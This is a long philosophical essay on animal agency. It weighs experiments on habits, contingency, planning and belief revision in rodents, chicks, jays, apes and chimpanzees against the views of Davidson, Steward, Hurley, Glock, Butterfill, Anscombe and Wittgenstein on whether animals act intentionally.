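With enough practice, an animal may keep making a movement even when it no longer wants the result. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, when presses were rewarded at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds, one group had two daily sessions and the other had seven.

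The researchers let the mice drink as much as they liked of one flavour for 45 minutes, instead of making them ill. On one test day the mice drank the flavour they had worked for, and on another they drank the other flavour, which made them equally full without putting them off the one they had earned. They could then press the lever for ten minutes, but it delivered nothing. The briefly trained mice pressed much less after drinking their fill of the earned flavour, but the mice with longer training pressed about as much on both days.

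Psychologists call the briefly trained mice's pressing goal-directed and the other mice's pressing habitual. An observer could not tell the two apart by watching the mice press the lever. When Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the mice with longer training became sensitive again to the drink's value.

The review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes many studies in which actions did not become habits even after extensive practice. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed a lever, and found that goal-directed control seemed to grow with training.

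Dickinson proposed in 1985 that an action stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences a strong correlation between how fast it responds and how much reward it gets. On this view, rewards that depend mainly on waiting should encourage habits, because pressing faster earns little extra reward. Garr, Bushra and colleagues varied this correlation across groups of rats and found that their pressing was sensitive to devaluation whatever the correlation. The distinction between goal-directed actions and habits is well supported, but researchers don't agree on what turns one into the other.

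### Breaking the link

We can state the link test with two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of a reward in any second when the animal presses the lever, and *q* the chance in any second when it doesn't. The contingency is *p* − *q*. If *p* is 10% and *q* is zero, pressing is the only way to get the reward. If both are 10%, a reward will still follow many presses, but pressing gains the animal nothing. If *q* is larger than *p*, the animal does better by leaving the lever alone.

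In *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, Hammond (1980) set the probability of water with and without a press, second by second, for 57 rats. He trained them all with a strongly positive contingency, then moved them to weaker, zero or negative ones, and they pressed less as the contingency weakened. This is hard to explain if reward simply strengthens whatever the animal has just done, because at zero contingency water still follows many presses. An associative theorist can reply that free water gives rats something else to do, such as waiting by the spout.

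The 2026 mouse study also used a negative contingency, which psychologists call an omission schedule. A drink arrived every 20 seconds without a press, but each press restarted the clock. The mice with longer training, which had already failed the value test, also failed this link test. They pressed more than the briefly trained mice and so got fewer drinks.

### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

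In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, in a narrow alley with a food cup that moved when they did. For half of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If the chick walked ten centimetres towards the cup, the cup moved twenty centimetres away, and the gap grew by ten. If the chick walked ten centimetres away, the cup followed by twenty, and the gap shrank by ten. So the chick could only reach the food by walking away from it. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it, just a bit further than if it had stayed still.

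Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days. The chicks that had to walk away from the cup succeeded on 35% of trials when only the cup moved, and on 22% when everything they could see moved with it. The control chicks succeeded on 99% and 94%, respectively. Many of the unsuccessful chicks kept chasing the cup down the alley, some so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger finally left the cup still, every group reached it on at least 96% of trials.

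Heyes and Dickinson used the experiment to argue that these chicks weren't running in order to get the food, since they kept running when doing so drove the food away. Someone who watched a chick run after its food would surely say that it was running to get the food.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that getting food on about 30% of trials might be enough to keep a chick believing that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson replied with data from a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual stimulus that signalled food. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died out, the food came back, and the pecking started again. This happened twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but instead it made the pigeon start pecking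 again.

The pigeon's behaviour strongly supports a Pavlovian explanation of its pecking, but the evidence from the chicks is more mixed. When only the cup moved, all but one of the chicks that had to walk away from the cup to get it at some point reached it four times in a row from the furthest starting point. They did this by walking to a piece of glittery tape that marked where the cup would meet them. Later they began turning towards the cup too early and chased it away. One of the chicks whose whole surroundings moved learned to sidestep along the alley with its head up, apparently watching the tape instead of the cup, and succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. But it too chased the cup away whenever it lowered its head in the wrong place.

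Hershberger thought the chicks did have intentions. In his account, a chick intends to *see* the food getting closer, and its legs move automatically to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. In the reversed alley, the same mechanism increases the difference. On his view, a chick can choose what to approach but not which way to walk to approach it.

This view has some merit. A driver reversing a trailer for the first time usually turns the wheel the wrong way, perhaps repeatedly, but she is obviously trying to get the trailer into the drive. Her steering fails the link test for a while, but that doesn't show that she has no goal. Unlike her, most of the chicks were still failing after a hundred trials. Their failure shows that beliefs about the effects of walking did not control their walking. It is weaker evidence that they weren't trying to get the food.

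### Acting for something later

In the experiments so far, the animal wants something now and can get it within seconds. Some experiments on planning remove the immediate payoff.

Western scrub-jays hide food and come back for it. In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (2007), Caroline Raby and colleagues, including Dickinson, shut jays in one of two compartments each morning, alternating between the two. They gave the birds breakfast in one and nothing in the other. The breakfast was powdered, so the birds couldn't hide it. One evening the jays unexpectedly got whole pine nuts, which they could hide in either compartment. They hid more in the one where they would otherwise have had no breakfast.

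To test whether the jays hide food wherever they have been hungry, the researchers served breakfast in both compartments, always peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When given both foods in the evening, the jays tended to hide each one in the compartment where it was never served. Hunger can't explain this pattern, but a built-in tendency to spread each kind of food around might.

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported similar behaviour in bonobos and orangutans. The apes first learned to use a tool to get food from an apparatus. They then had to choose a tool while they couldn't reach the apparatus, take it to another room and bring it back an hour later. They did this more often than chance would predict, and some did it after a whole night. The apes did worse when the experimenters gave them food just for returning with the tool, with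 no apparatus to use it on. This counts against the associative explanation that the tool itself had become attractive through its connection with food.

An ape that carries a tool away to use the next day seems to have what Anscombe called intention for the future, although it doesn't say what it is going to do.

### When the evidence turns out to be bad

An animal looking for food may also have to change its mind about where the food is. In experiments reported in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), chimpanzees got a clue about which box held food, chose a box, and then got a weaker or stronger clue favouring a different one. The University of St Andrews' *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (2025) gives examples of the clues, such as shaking a box so that it made a sound and showing the animal what was inside. The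 chimpanzees kept their first choice when the new evidence was weaker and switched when it was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicted.

*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees (2026)*, a conference abstract, gives figures for four studies of this kind. In two of them, 15 chimpanzees were much more likely to switch when the weak evidence came first. Switching this way may not require much thought, because an animal could add up how strongly each box is connected with food and choose the one with the higher total.

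The next study, with 22 chimpanzees, is harder to explain this way. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a location because it saw what looked like food there through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a clear screen, in which case the food could have been real. In another version, the chimpanzee chose a location because it heard a rattle, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. The chimpanzees switched locations more often after seeing the picture or the stone than after seeing the clear screen or the leaf.

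Neither discovery was direct evidence for the other location. A chimpanzee that simply chose whatever looked like food should, if anything, have stayed with the apple picture. Neither a stone nor a leaf is food, so the chimpanzees' different responses to them seem to depend on knowing which one rattles. An associative theorist could say that the chimpanzees had learned to link stones with rattling, and that this link competed with the one between rattling and food. That is possible, but it already requires the animal to keep track of why it expected food there.

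In the fourth study, a competitor chose the opposite location. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they had it. The result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = .043).

Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate" conflicting evidence, that is, they think about the evidence as well as the food. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that changing one's mind when a reason is defeated shows awareness of why one held the belief. This claim goes further than the behaviour shows, because an animal could respond to the loss of a reason without thinking of it *as* a reason. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Schleihauf suggests that humans may still be set apart because "we give and ask for reasons."

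### From goal-directed to intentional

If an animal passes both the value test and the link test, its behaviour depends on a particular outcome and on the behaviour being a way to get it, which is more than making movements that usually end well. We can also use the tests to distinguish between descriptions of the same behaviour without asking the animal anything. A rat pressing a lever is earning pellets and also wearing out a spring. If spoiling the pellets reduces the pressing and replacing the spring makes no difference, we have grounds for saying that the rat presses the lever to get pellets. The man at the pump gives roughly this kind of information when someone asks him "Why?"

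Passing the tests doesn't show that the rat *believes* pressing causes pellets to arrive. It rules out some associative explanations, particularly those that leave out the outcome, but not all of them. Manusky and colleagues describe goal-directed action as resting on associations between actions and outcomes, and the rat may have nothing more than such an association. Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, sets out the standard contrast between mere responses, which associations can explain, and purposive actions, which we have to explain by showing how they made sense to the agent. He argues that purposive action comes in at least two kinds, because neither of two models fits every case.

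People also do things on purpose that would fail the devaluation test. A woman who locks her front door every morning from habit may lock it even when her husband is right behind her and about to leave too. That is a slip, but the same habit is at work on ordinary mornings, when she surely locks the door intentionally. The woman who gouges the eyes out of a photograph isn't trying to bring anything about, so there is no outcome to devalue. Allen and Bekoff made the related point that an animal's mental state might cause behaviour that isn't a rational way to satisfy it. Heyes and Dickinson accept that this may happen, but ask how anyone could tell such behaviour from behaviour with no belief or desire behind it. We can ask a person, but with an animal there may be no way to tell.

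Well-fed cats still hunt, but this may not mean that they fail the value test, because a cat may hunt for the catch rather than the meal. In that case, the experimenter would have to find a way to devalue the catch. The results for rats don't settle what the cat is doing, but they make it hard to insist that no animal without language acts for a goal. Whether acting for a goal also means acting for a reason is a separate question. Arruda and Povinelli (2015), in *Chimps as secret agents*, think that chimpanzees do act for reasons, even if they can't consider those reasons as their own.

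## Must an agent have reasons, and can an animal have them?

A rat that presses a lever less after its food has made it ill seems to act for a goal. Some philosophers can accept this and still deny that the rat acts intentionally, or even that it acts at all, because they think acting requires capacities that animals don't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version of this argument.

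1. Anything that acts must have certain features.
2. Animals do not have those features.
3. Therefore animals do not act.

Aristotle thought the feature animals lack is the ability to deliberate. Others have proposed beliefs, reasons or language. Sceptics need a feature that action requires and animals lack, but the more demanding the feature, the harder it is to show that action requires it. Cats can't construct arguments, for example, but it is hard to show that nobody could act without constructing one. Some awareness of one's surroundings is clearly necessary for action, but cats have that.

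### Davidson and the dog at the wrong tree

Davidson connected action with language in four steps.

- Anyone who acts intentionally acts for a reason.
- Anyone who acts for a reason has beliefs.
- Anyone who has beliefs has the concept of belief.
- Anyone who has the concept of belief has a language.

If all four are true, a creature without language never acts intentionally. Davidson would apparently also have to say that it never acts at all, since he counts an event as an action only if it is intentional under some description.

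For Davidson, a reason consists of a desire and a belief. A woman crosses the road because she wants bread and believes that the bakery is on the other side. Without the belief, her wanting bread wouldn't explain why she crossed.

Dogs look as if they have beliefs. In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson discusses a story that the philosopher Norman Malcolm told to show that dogs think. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs toward an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, runs on to the oak and paws at the trunk. There is no cat in the oak for the dog to respond to, so it is natural to say that the dog *thinks* the cat is up there.

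Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, sets out three arguments Davidson gave against taking talk of animals' beliefs literally. One is that we can't tell which belief an animal has. Couto imagines a dog, Fido, who wags his tail because, as we would say, he believes his owner is home. His owner is also the President of the United States. We could ask a person whether they believe that the President is home, but nothing Fido does seems to settle whether he believes it.

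Another argument is that a belief is about a particular thing only because of its connections with other beliefs. Someone who believes that a cat is up a tree also believes, say, that trees have leaves and roots and don't fly. No single one of these further beliefs is required, but without a good number of them we have no grounds for saying that the first belief is about *trees*.

These two arguments show that our sentences describe a dog's mind poorly. But a belief that is hard to put into words may still be a belief, and experiments could help us word it. If the dog treats squirrels and cats exactly alike, perhaps it believes only that something worth chasing is up there.

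Davidson relied most on a third argument, that believing requires the concept of belief. To believe something is to take it to be true, and he thought nobody could do that without understanding that it might be false. A teaching note on the paper, *Donald Davidson*, gives the example of male wasps that mate with the hammer orchid because part of the flower looks like a female wasp. Whether a wasp has made a mistake depends on whether it was trying to mate or to produce young. Wasps don't distinguish the two, so the wasp has no belief here that could be mistaken.

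Davidson also thought that we get the idea of a mistake from communicating with others. The same note gives a hypothetical example of two monkeys that scream when they see lions. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other can see both the lion and its companion's reaction, so it has an example of getting something wrong. A solitary monkey could make the same mistake but could never think of it as a mistake.

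A creature can probably have beliefs without understanding what belief is. Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, reports that most psychologists think children don't begin to attribute full beliefs to others until at least halfway through their second year, and that children take several years to master this ability. Yet a one-year-old who looks for her shoe under the bed already seems to believe that it is there.

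Davidson could require less, since he treated surprise as a sign of having the concept of belief, and the child may be surprised when the shoe isn't there. But then it is no longer clear why the concept requires language. Steward describes an experiment by György Gergely and colleagues in which one-year-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, as if they had expected the direct route. Perhaps they noticed a mismatch without thinking "I was wrong", but we would then need an argument that every believer must be able to think that.

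The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock also finds this third argument unconvincing. In a 2000 paper, he takes the other two more seriously, as showing how far thought depends on language, and concludes that animals can have simple thoughts.

Couto thinks that most readers have misunderstood Davidson. On her reading, he meant to show only that we could never confirm that animals think, not that they don't. His argument would then leave open whether the dog at the oak does anything intentionally, but we would never be entitled to say that it does. This would still weaken the case against the reason-giving definition, because nobody could confirm that the dog is a counterexample.

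### Stoecker and Hampshire

In "Why Animals Can't Act" (2009), Ralf Stoecker argues that agents must be able to act on the basis of arguments, a different requirement from having the concept of belief. By an argument he means a ground on which someone might reasonably act, whether or not anyone states it aloud. An animal could have beliefs and still fail this requirement, if its beliefs caused its behavior but it couldn't treat anything as a ground for acting.

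Whether an animal can act on a ground depends on what acting on a ground requires. If responding to the ground appropriately is enough, the chimpanzees that changed their choice when they found a stone that could have made the rattle may well qualify. If the agent has to weigh the ground first, many human actions don't qualify either. The woman who locks her front door from habit does so intentionally, without weighing anything.

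In *Thought and Action* (1959), the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought it made no sense to attribute an intention to an animal that had no way of announcing, to itself or to others, what it was going to do. He meant that such an animal has no intentions, not that its intentions are hidden from us.

Hampshire's argument doesn't rely on a claim about belief, so proving that dogs have beliefs wouldn't answer it. The apes that kept a tool overnight are a better reply. What an ape carries away in the evening depends on what it can use the next day, which gives us some grounds for attributing an intention to it even though it has announced nothing. Hampshire could object that the words "it intends to use the tool tomorrow" are ours and not the ape's. That is true, but a description in our words can still be true of something that has no language, as when we say that a plant needs water.

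### Agents without beliefs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls scepticism about animal agency a moribund view with few defenders. Those who reject the view disagree about where it goes wrong.

Steward is willing to grant that animals may have no beliefs, but she denies that acting requires them. When a cockerel hurries across a farmyard, we might say that it has seen a dog, wants shade or is trying to get nearer to the hens. None of these explanations mentions a belief. To believe is to believe *that* something is so, whereas a cockerel can simply want a thing, such as shade.

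On Steward's account, an agent can move at least part of its body, has some kind of subjective point of view, and has at least simple states such as wanting, perceiving and trying. It also settles some of its own movements, meaning that nothing beforehand made those exact movements inevitable. Instinct may ensure that a cow grazes, but the cow settles where in the field it walks.

Steward argues that people have this idea of an agent long before they have the idea of belief. Seven-month-old infants look longer when one object sets another moving without touching it than when the two make contact. This difference disappears when people replace the objects. The infants seem to know already that people can start moving by themselves.

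This is evidence about how we think, and we could be wrong. The one-year-olds, for example, seem to have thought that a circle on a screen had a goal. Steward accepts that we can discover such mistakes. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, may look purposeful under a microscope. But if a few simple equations govern its swimming, she says, there is nothing left for it to settle, and it isn't an agent. She doesn't claim to have proved that cats are different, and she allows that her account might exclude even human beings. Readers who think people could act even if earlier events determined everything will want to drop the requirement that an agent settle something.

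In a later piece also called *Animal Agency*, Steward (2022) replies to the sceptic that if a theory implies that animals can't act, perhaps we should doubt the theory. She borrows an example from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A spider walks across the ground. Then a child ties strings to its legs and makes them move in the same way. The spider moves its legs in the first case but not in the second, and we can see this without knowing whether spiders have beliefs or intentions.

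The spider is a good counterexample to the claim that animals never act, but it doesn't show that any animal acts *intentionally*. Steward says that someone who absent-mindedly scratches an itch acts without intending to, and the spider's steps might be like that. Showing that animals act intentionally requires her point about trying. If a cat is trying to catch a bird, it is hard to see what more is needed for the cat to be stalking it on purpose.

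The American philosopher Fred Dretske also demanded less of agents than Davidson did. In a 1999 paper, he argued that agency requires only the capacity to represent the world, by which he meant, roughly, a response learned from experience. A bird that has eaten a foul-tasting butterfly and now avoids similar ones would qualify, but a sunflower turning towards the light would not. This may be enough for some kind of agency, but it seems too little for intentional action, since Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound but didn't do so on purpose.

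### Reasons that work only in some places

Susan Hurley holds that an agent who acts intentionally has reasons, but denies that it needs general concepts to have them. A person who understands "the cat is up the tree" can reuse the parts of that thought to think about a bird up the tree or the cat under the bed, and can draw conclusions unrelated to her immediate needs. *Making sense of animals* argues that acting for a reason takes much less flexibility than this.

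To act for reasons, an agent must be able to pursue one end by different means, and to respond to the same sight differently when it has different ends. It must also be able to make mistakes by its own standards, for instance by using a method that defeats its purpose. An animal may meet these conditions in some situations and not in others. Hurley calls the result "islands of practical rationality". Suppose a monkey can work out from two fights which of three rivals is the strongest, but can't work out from two comparisons which of three piles of fruit is the largest. It may still have reasons of its own for avoiding the strongest rival.

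Hurley distinguishes a thinner and a richer sense of "having reasons". In the thinner sense, an agent's reasons make its action appropriate from its own point of view. In the richer sense, the agent can also use those reasons in general reasoning. She thinks sceptics slide from the plausible claim that every agent has reasons in the thinner sense to requiring reasons in the richer sense.

This also helps with Davidson's point about mistakes. The dog at the oak has made a mistake, given that it wants the cat. Davidson requires the dog to be able to recognise this as a mistake, while Hurley requires only that it can make one and then try something else. Her condition seems the better one for action, because trying something else is what changes the dog's chances of catching the cat. But she adds that a reason must cause the action "in the right way", and this phrase needs as much explaining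 for dogs as for people.

### Acting for a reason one cannot state

Glock thinks that animals can act for reasons because reasons are facts. If it is raining, my reason for taking an umbrella is the rain, not my belief that it is raining, since the rain is what makes the umbrella a good idea. Glock sees this as his real disagreement with Davidson, who officially counts beliefs and desires as reasons.

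Niederl (2021), in *Practical Animal Reasoning*, lays out Glock's argument that some animals act in the light of reasons. Animals behave, meaning that they use perception to satisfy their needs. Some can also respond to the same stimulus in different ways, and so can learn from experience. These animals act in the light of facts, and reasons are facts. The cat's reason for creeping towards the tree would then be that there is a bird on a low branch.

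The German philosopher Geert Keil doesn't think this avoids the problem of belief. Rain that I haven't noticed can't be my reason for taking an umbrella, and Glock allows for this by saying that agents act in the light of facts *as they see them*. Keil replies in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism* that this qualification makes Glock's view much like Davidson's, because what matters is again how the agent takes things to be. Starzak and Schlicht (2023) likewise hold in *Can affordances be reasons?* that, even if reasons are facts, the agent must stand in some cognitive relation to them.

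Keil is right that the cat has to be aware of the bird. But seeing the bird may be enough, and if it is, Glock can combine his view with Steward's without appealing to belief.

Keil raises a sharper objection to Glock, who holds that my reason for doing something is whatever I would or could sincerely answer if asked why I was doing it. This is very close to the reason-giving definition, and Keil observes that animals neither ask nor answer such questions. Glock can't keep the remark as an account of what reasons are and also say that cats have them. He could withdraw it, or treat it as a way of finding out what a human being's reason is.

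In *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019), Glock distinguishes the ability to act for reasons from the ability to reflect on them, a distinction that fits the cat. Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó go further in a 2024 paper, arguing that some animals respond to reasons *as* reasons. In one experiment they cite, a person pointed dogs to the box that held food, then sometimes to an empty box, and then reliably to the food again. In the last stage, the dogs tended to ignore this person but still followed a newcomer's pointing. Perhaps they thought the first person's pointing was poor evidence.

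Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, answer that the dogs may simply have stopped associating that person's pointing with food, because they had gone to the empty box themselves. They suggest testing whether an animal can learn from others that a source is unreliable, without being disappointed by it first-hand. They think much the same complaint applies to the recent belief-revision experiments with chimpanzees, in which, on their reading, new evidence overrode the old. That reading seems less clearly right for the experiment with the rattle, because finding a stone didn't show that there was no food. The cat's case doesn't depend on who is right, because if Glock's distinction holds, a cat can act for a reason without ever assessing one.

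### Two kinds of purposive action

Butterfill draws a similar distinction but uses the phrase "for a reason" only for actions that happen partly because the agent *takes* them to be reasonable. Suppose we see the last bus about to leave and start running. We are running on purpose, and there are good reasons to run, since we might reach the bus in time or the driver might see us and wait. But we may not have either thought in mind, or care which is correct. Such an action happens because it is in fact reasonable, and Butterfill calls it "information-based but unreflective".

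In another of Butterfill's examples, Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. This might work because she likes lilies, or because she likes getting flowers of any kind. Some philosophers say Ashwin's reason depends on what he believes about Sarah, while others say it depends on how this kind of action normally succeeds. On the second view, if buying people lilies has worked in the past because they liked lilies, Sarah's liking lilies is his reason. Butterfill thinks each side has described a different kind of purposive action. The second view seems to suit the cat. Creeping works because birds tend not to notice slow movements, and this can explain why cats creep even if no cat has ever thought about what birds notice.

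Arruda and Povinelli object to the way many philosophers divide human action from the merely purposive action of animals. These philosophers call the capacity to act for reasons the hallmark of intentional agency, but they also say that a chimpanzee acts intentionally just by pursuing a purpose, which supposedly doesn't require that capacity. The two claims are inconsistent. Arruda and Povinelli prefer to say that a chimpanzee pulling a banana towards her with a stick does act for a reason, although she can't consider it as her own. They call this "reason-directed" action and contrast it with the "reason-considered" action of adult humans.

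Butterfill can escape the contradiction by denying that all intentional action is action for a reason in his sense. This doesn't separate people from animals, since people also act intentionally without such reasons, as when they run for a bus. His two kinds of intentional action look much like Arruda and Povinelli's, and the disagreement is partly over whether to say that someone acts *for* a reason that she never thinks of as one. But it isn't only verbal, because Arruda and Povinelli can say that all intentional actions are done for reasons, while Butterfill has to find something else that they have in common.

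### What the cat can refute

If we extend the reason-giving definition to every agent, a cat stalking a bird is enough to refute it. The cat acts intentionally but would give no reason, so giving a reason cannot be necessary for acting intentionally.

The cat doesn't refute the sufficiency claim, because that would take another case like the cook and the hot pan, and an animal that never gives reasons can't provide one.

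The example of the cat rules out only those analyses that require speech or another ability cats lack. An analysis in terms of wanting, perceiving and trying might still cover the cat, provided we could explain trying without already using the idea of doing something on purpose. So might an analysis that requires the right mental causes. We would therefore need a different argument to show that no reductive analysis will work.

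### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to limit the definition to agents who have a language. The cat is then no longer a counterexample, but the definition doesn't help us understand the cat's actions either. The finger-drummer who has no reason to give also remains a counterexample. The restriction raises a further problem with a child who has just begun to answer "Why?" She was already reaching for biscuits last year, before she could explain herself. On the restricted definition, her reaching is intentional now because she would explain it, so last year either it wasn't intentional or something else made it so.

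A defender could say that language changes the whole life of the creature that has it. Steward describes a view of this kind, which she credits to Boyle's reading of Aristotle. On this view, reason transforms the animal life it belongs to, rather than adding one more ability to it. If this is right, we have a principled ground for treating speakers separately. But it doesn't follow that giving reasons is what makes a speaker's action intentional, since language could transform our actions in other ways.

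Alternatively, we could require that agents *have* reasons and drop the requirement that they give them. The cat and the man who lost his speech after a stroke may then qualify, but idle finger-drumming and gouging out the eyes in a photograph from hatred still don't. Having a reason is also not enough to make an action intentional. The cook had an excellent reason to move her hand, but it jerked away from the heat by reflex. The definition must therefore require that the agent acts *for* the reason she has, and we must then explain what "for" adds. If it means that the reason causes the action in the right way, the definition is close to a causal theory. If it means that the agent acts intentionally in view of the reason, the definition is circular.

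The remaining way to repair the definition is to define two kinds of intentional action. A speaker's action would be intentional if she would give a reason for it, and an animal's action would be intentional if it passed something like the value and link tests. This fits our reactions to the cat and the woman crossing the road, but for speakers it keeps all the problems of the original definition.

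It also doesn't explain why both count as *intentional* action. The woman and the cat can both be chasing the same bird out of the same kitchen, each adjusting to where it flies, so it is hard to believe that "intentional" covers two things with little in common, the way "jade" names two different minerals that look alike. If their actions do share a feature that makes them intentional, that feature is what we wanted to define, and it can't be giving reasons, because the cat doesn't give any.

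## How can an animal have an intention that it cannot express?

Wittgenstein asked in *Philosophical Investigations* what the natural expression of an intention is, and told his readers to look at a cat stalking a bird. He was arguing against the idea that an intention is a private experience, like a tickle, that accompanies everything we mean to do. Duncan Richter explains in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* that Wittgenstein wanted us to look at what people do and at the circumstances. A man who is ashamed of a cruel remark is ashamed of the whole incident, including his words and tone, and his intention lay partly in those.

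Anscombe agreed that the cat intends to catch the bird, but she denied that its stalking *expresses* this intention. She thought one might as well say that a car's stalling expresses that it is about to stop. In her view, people express intentions only by convention.

### Why stalking is not an expression of intention

Mikel Burley thinks the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "expression", since a cat can't choose to reveal its intention but may still display it. Richter replies that Anscombe doesn't deny this. She was contrasting intention with emotion, and a frightened cat doesn't choose to reveal its fear either. So if fear has a natural expression and intention has none, the difference must lie in something other than choice.

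Aucouturier (2021), in *Emotions, intentions and their expressions*, distinguishes expressions of emotion from expressions of intention by what the words do. A frightened look and the words "I'm afraid" can convey the same thing. But no look or cry is typical of people who intend to go for a walk, so "I'm going for a walk" doesn't replace one. The sentence is also about the future, and it can turn out to be false. If a woman says "I'm just going to get up" and stays in bed, we can ask her why she didn't get up, and she can't reply that she wasn't talking about the future. A scream or a cat's slinking is neither true nor false.

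Martin Gustafsson draws the distinction differently. In *Anscombe on Animal Intention* (2012), he points out that the cat's slinking is itself a step towards catching the bird, whereas saying what one is going to do usually isn't a step towards doing it. In *Anscombe's Bird, Wittgenstein's Cat* (2016), he adds that the cat's behaviour and its intention are too closely bound together for one to express the other. Without the intention, the cat's movements wouldn't be stalking. A person can lie when she says that she is going to the museum, but if she walks towards it to mislead someone who is following her, her walking still carries out her intention to deceive.

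Richter changed his mind about how much this matters. In a 2017 draft, *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on animals*, he thought that each philosopher could be right given their own aims. He later sided with Anscombe because the phrase "natural expression" makes intentions sound like sensations, though he knows of nobody it has misled. Anscombe and Wittgenstein largely agree about the cat, since both think it has an intention and that we can tell.

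### Asking "Why?" about a cat

A cat can't answer Anscombe's question "Why?", but we can ask the question about the cat and answer it ourselves. Near the end of *Intention*, she imagines someone asking why a cat is crouching and slinking. The reply is that the cat is stalking a bird, which we can see because its eye is fixed on the bird.

The cat's action has the same structure as that of the man at the pump. He was poisoning the household in pumping the water, and the cat is stalking a bird in crouching and slinking. We start with a description close to the cat's bare movements, then give a wider one that includes what the movements are for. Anscombe adds that the cat perceives the bird, and that what the cat does if it catches the bird matters. She describes a dog scratching at a door with meat behind it in much the same way. The dog is trying to get to the meat, which it knows, or at least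 thinks, is there.

Anscombe can therefore keep the question "Why?" and still grant intentions to animals, because the question only needs an answer of the right kind, and we give that answer for the cat.

There is a gap in this, however, because a cat cannot tell us that it hadn't noticed the seedlings it was flattening as it stalked, whereas the man at the pump could say that he hadn't noticed the rhythm he was clicking out.

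### The bird on the limed twig

Anscombe returned to animals in "Under a Description" (1979). Some people had asked how an intention can always be "under a description" if animals without language have intentions. She answered with a bird that lands on a twig to peck at seed. The twig is smeared with bird-lime, a sticky substance used to trap birds. The bird wants to land on the twig but not in bird-lime, so its one landing is intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second. The bird's lack of language, she says, "has no bearing on this".

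When we say that the bird landed on the twig intentionally, we use our own description to say what it wanted. We don't imply that the bird had any thoughts about descriptions. She suspects that people who find this puzzling imagine the description written somewhere inside the agent.

Someone might add that the bird *took* landing on the twig to be a way of getting at the seed. Anscombe allows this, in the sense in which we say that a bird flying at a window thinks it can get out that way. She regards it as a roundabout way of saying what the bird wanted to do. She thinks we can call the landing intentional without deciding whether birds really have beliefs. Davidson's doubts about animal belief are therefore no direct objection to her example, although he would insist that acting intentionally requires beliefs.

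The example shows how a bird's action can be intentional under one description and not under another. It doesn't show what makes "landing on the twig" the right description. Many other descriptions are true of the same landing, perhaps including "landing on the oldest twig in the garden."

### Choosing the description that makes sense

In their commentary on Anscombe's remarks about expression, Richard Moran and Martin Stone say that we apply the descriptions ourselves. As Richter presents their view, we want a description that makes the bird's behaviour intelligible, given what we know it is seeking and what it regards as good for it. "Landing on the twig to get at the seed" makes sense of what the bird did, but "landing in glue" doesn't.

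Moran and Stone give words a special role because an intention sets a standard for success. If I say I'm going to catch a certain train and then miss it, what I said determines what I failed to do. They think no natural behaviour can set such a standard, and that a cat's movements indicate only what the cat actually goes on to do.

An animal can intend one thing and end up doing another. When a cat walks into a trap, its movements beforehand showed that it was after the bait, but it got caught. Castañón Schroder (2025), in *From Practical Knowledge to Forms of Life*, takes another example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a cat stays poised to attack after a bird has hidden in a tree. If the bird has already flown out of the other side, the cat is mistaken, whether or not anyone is there to put the mistake into words.

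Moran and Stone accept that we sometimes see people making mistakes, such as someone brushing a wall after forgetting to dip her brush in the paint. They say we can see what has gone wrong because we grasp a description that a person could give in answer to "Why?". The painter could correct us if we had picked the wrong description, but a dog barking up an empty tree could not.

Gustafsson thinks their view therefore turns animal intentions into "a piece of anthropomorphic fiction". He also finds it circular, because we are supposed to choose our description by relying on what we already know the bird is seeking, when we were asking how we could know this.

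The circularity seems the less serious of his two complaints. We could guess that the bird is after seed, describe its landing accordingly, and drop the guess if it ignores the seed and starts pulling at the bark. We often work out what strangers are doing this way. But if the bird's behaviour can overturn our description, then the behaviour sets a standard without words, and Moran and Stone have to give up their claim that only words can set one.

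### What is good for a bird

Gustafsson himself answers that the kind of animal settles the matter. Pecking at seed is good for birds of this sort, but getting stuck in bird-lime is not. What is good for a species doesn't depend on what observers find intelligible, so our descriptions of the bird are not arbitrary. He believes that Anscombe held a view of this kind, under the influence of Aristotle and Aquinas.

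Richter doubts that she did, and he has counterexamples to the view itself. We can see that a bird is trying to peck at seed without knowing the bird's species. A dog may obviously be chasing a ball, even if chasing balls does little for dogs. And a dog may try to eat chocolate, which can poison it. The dog intends to eat the chocolate, although it doesn't intend to do something harmful.

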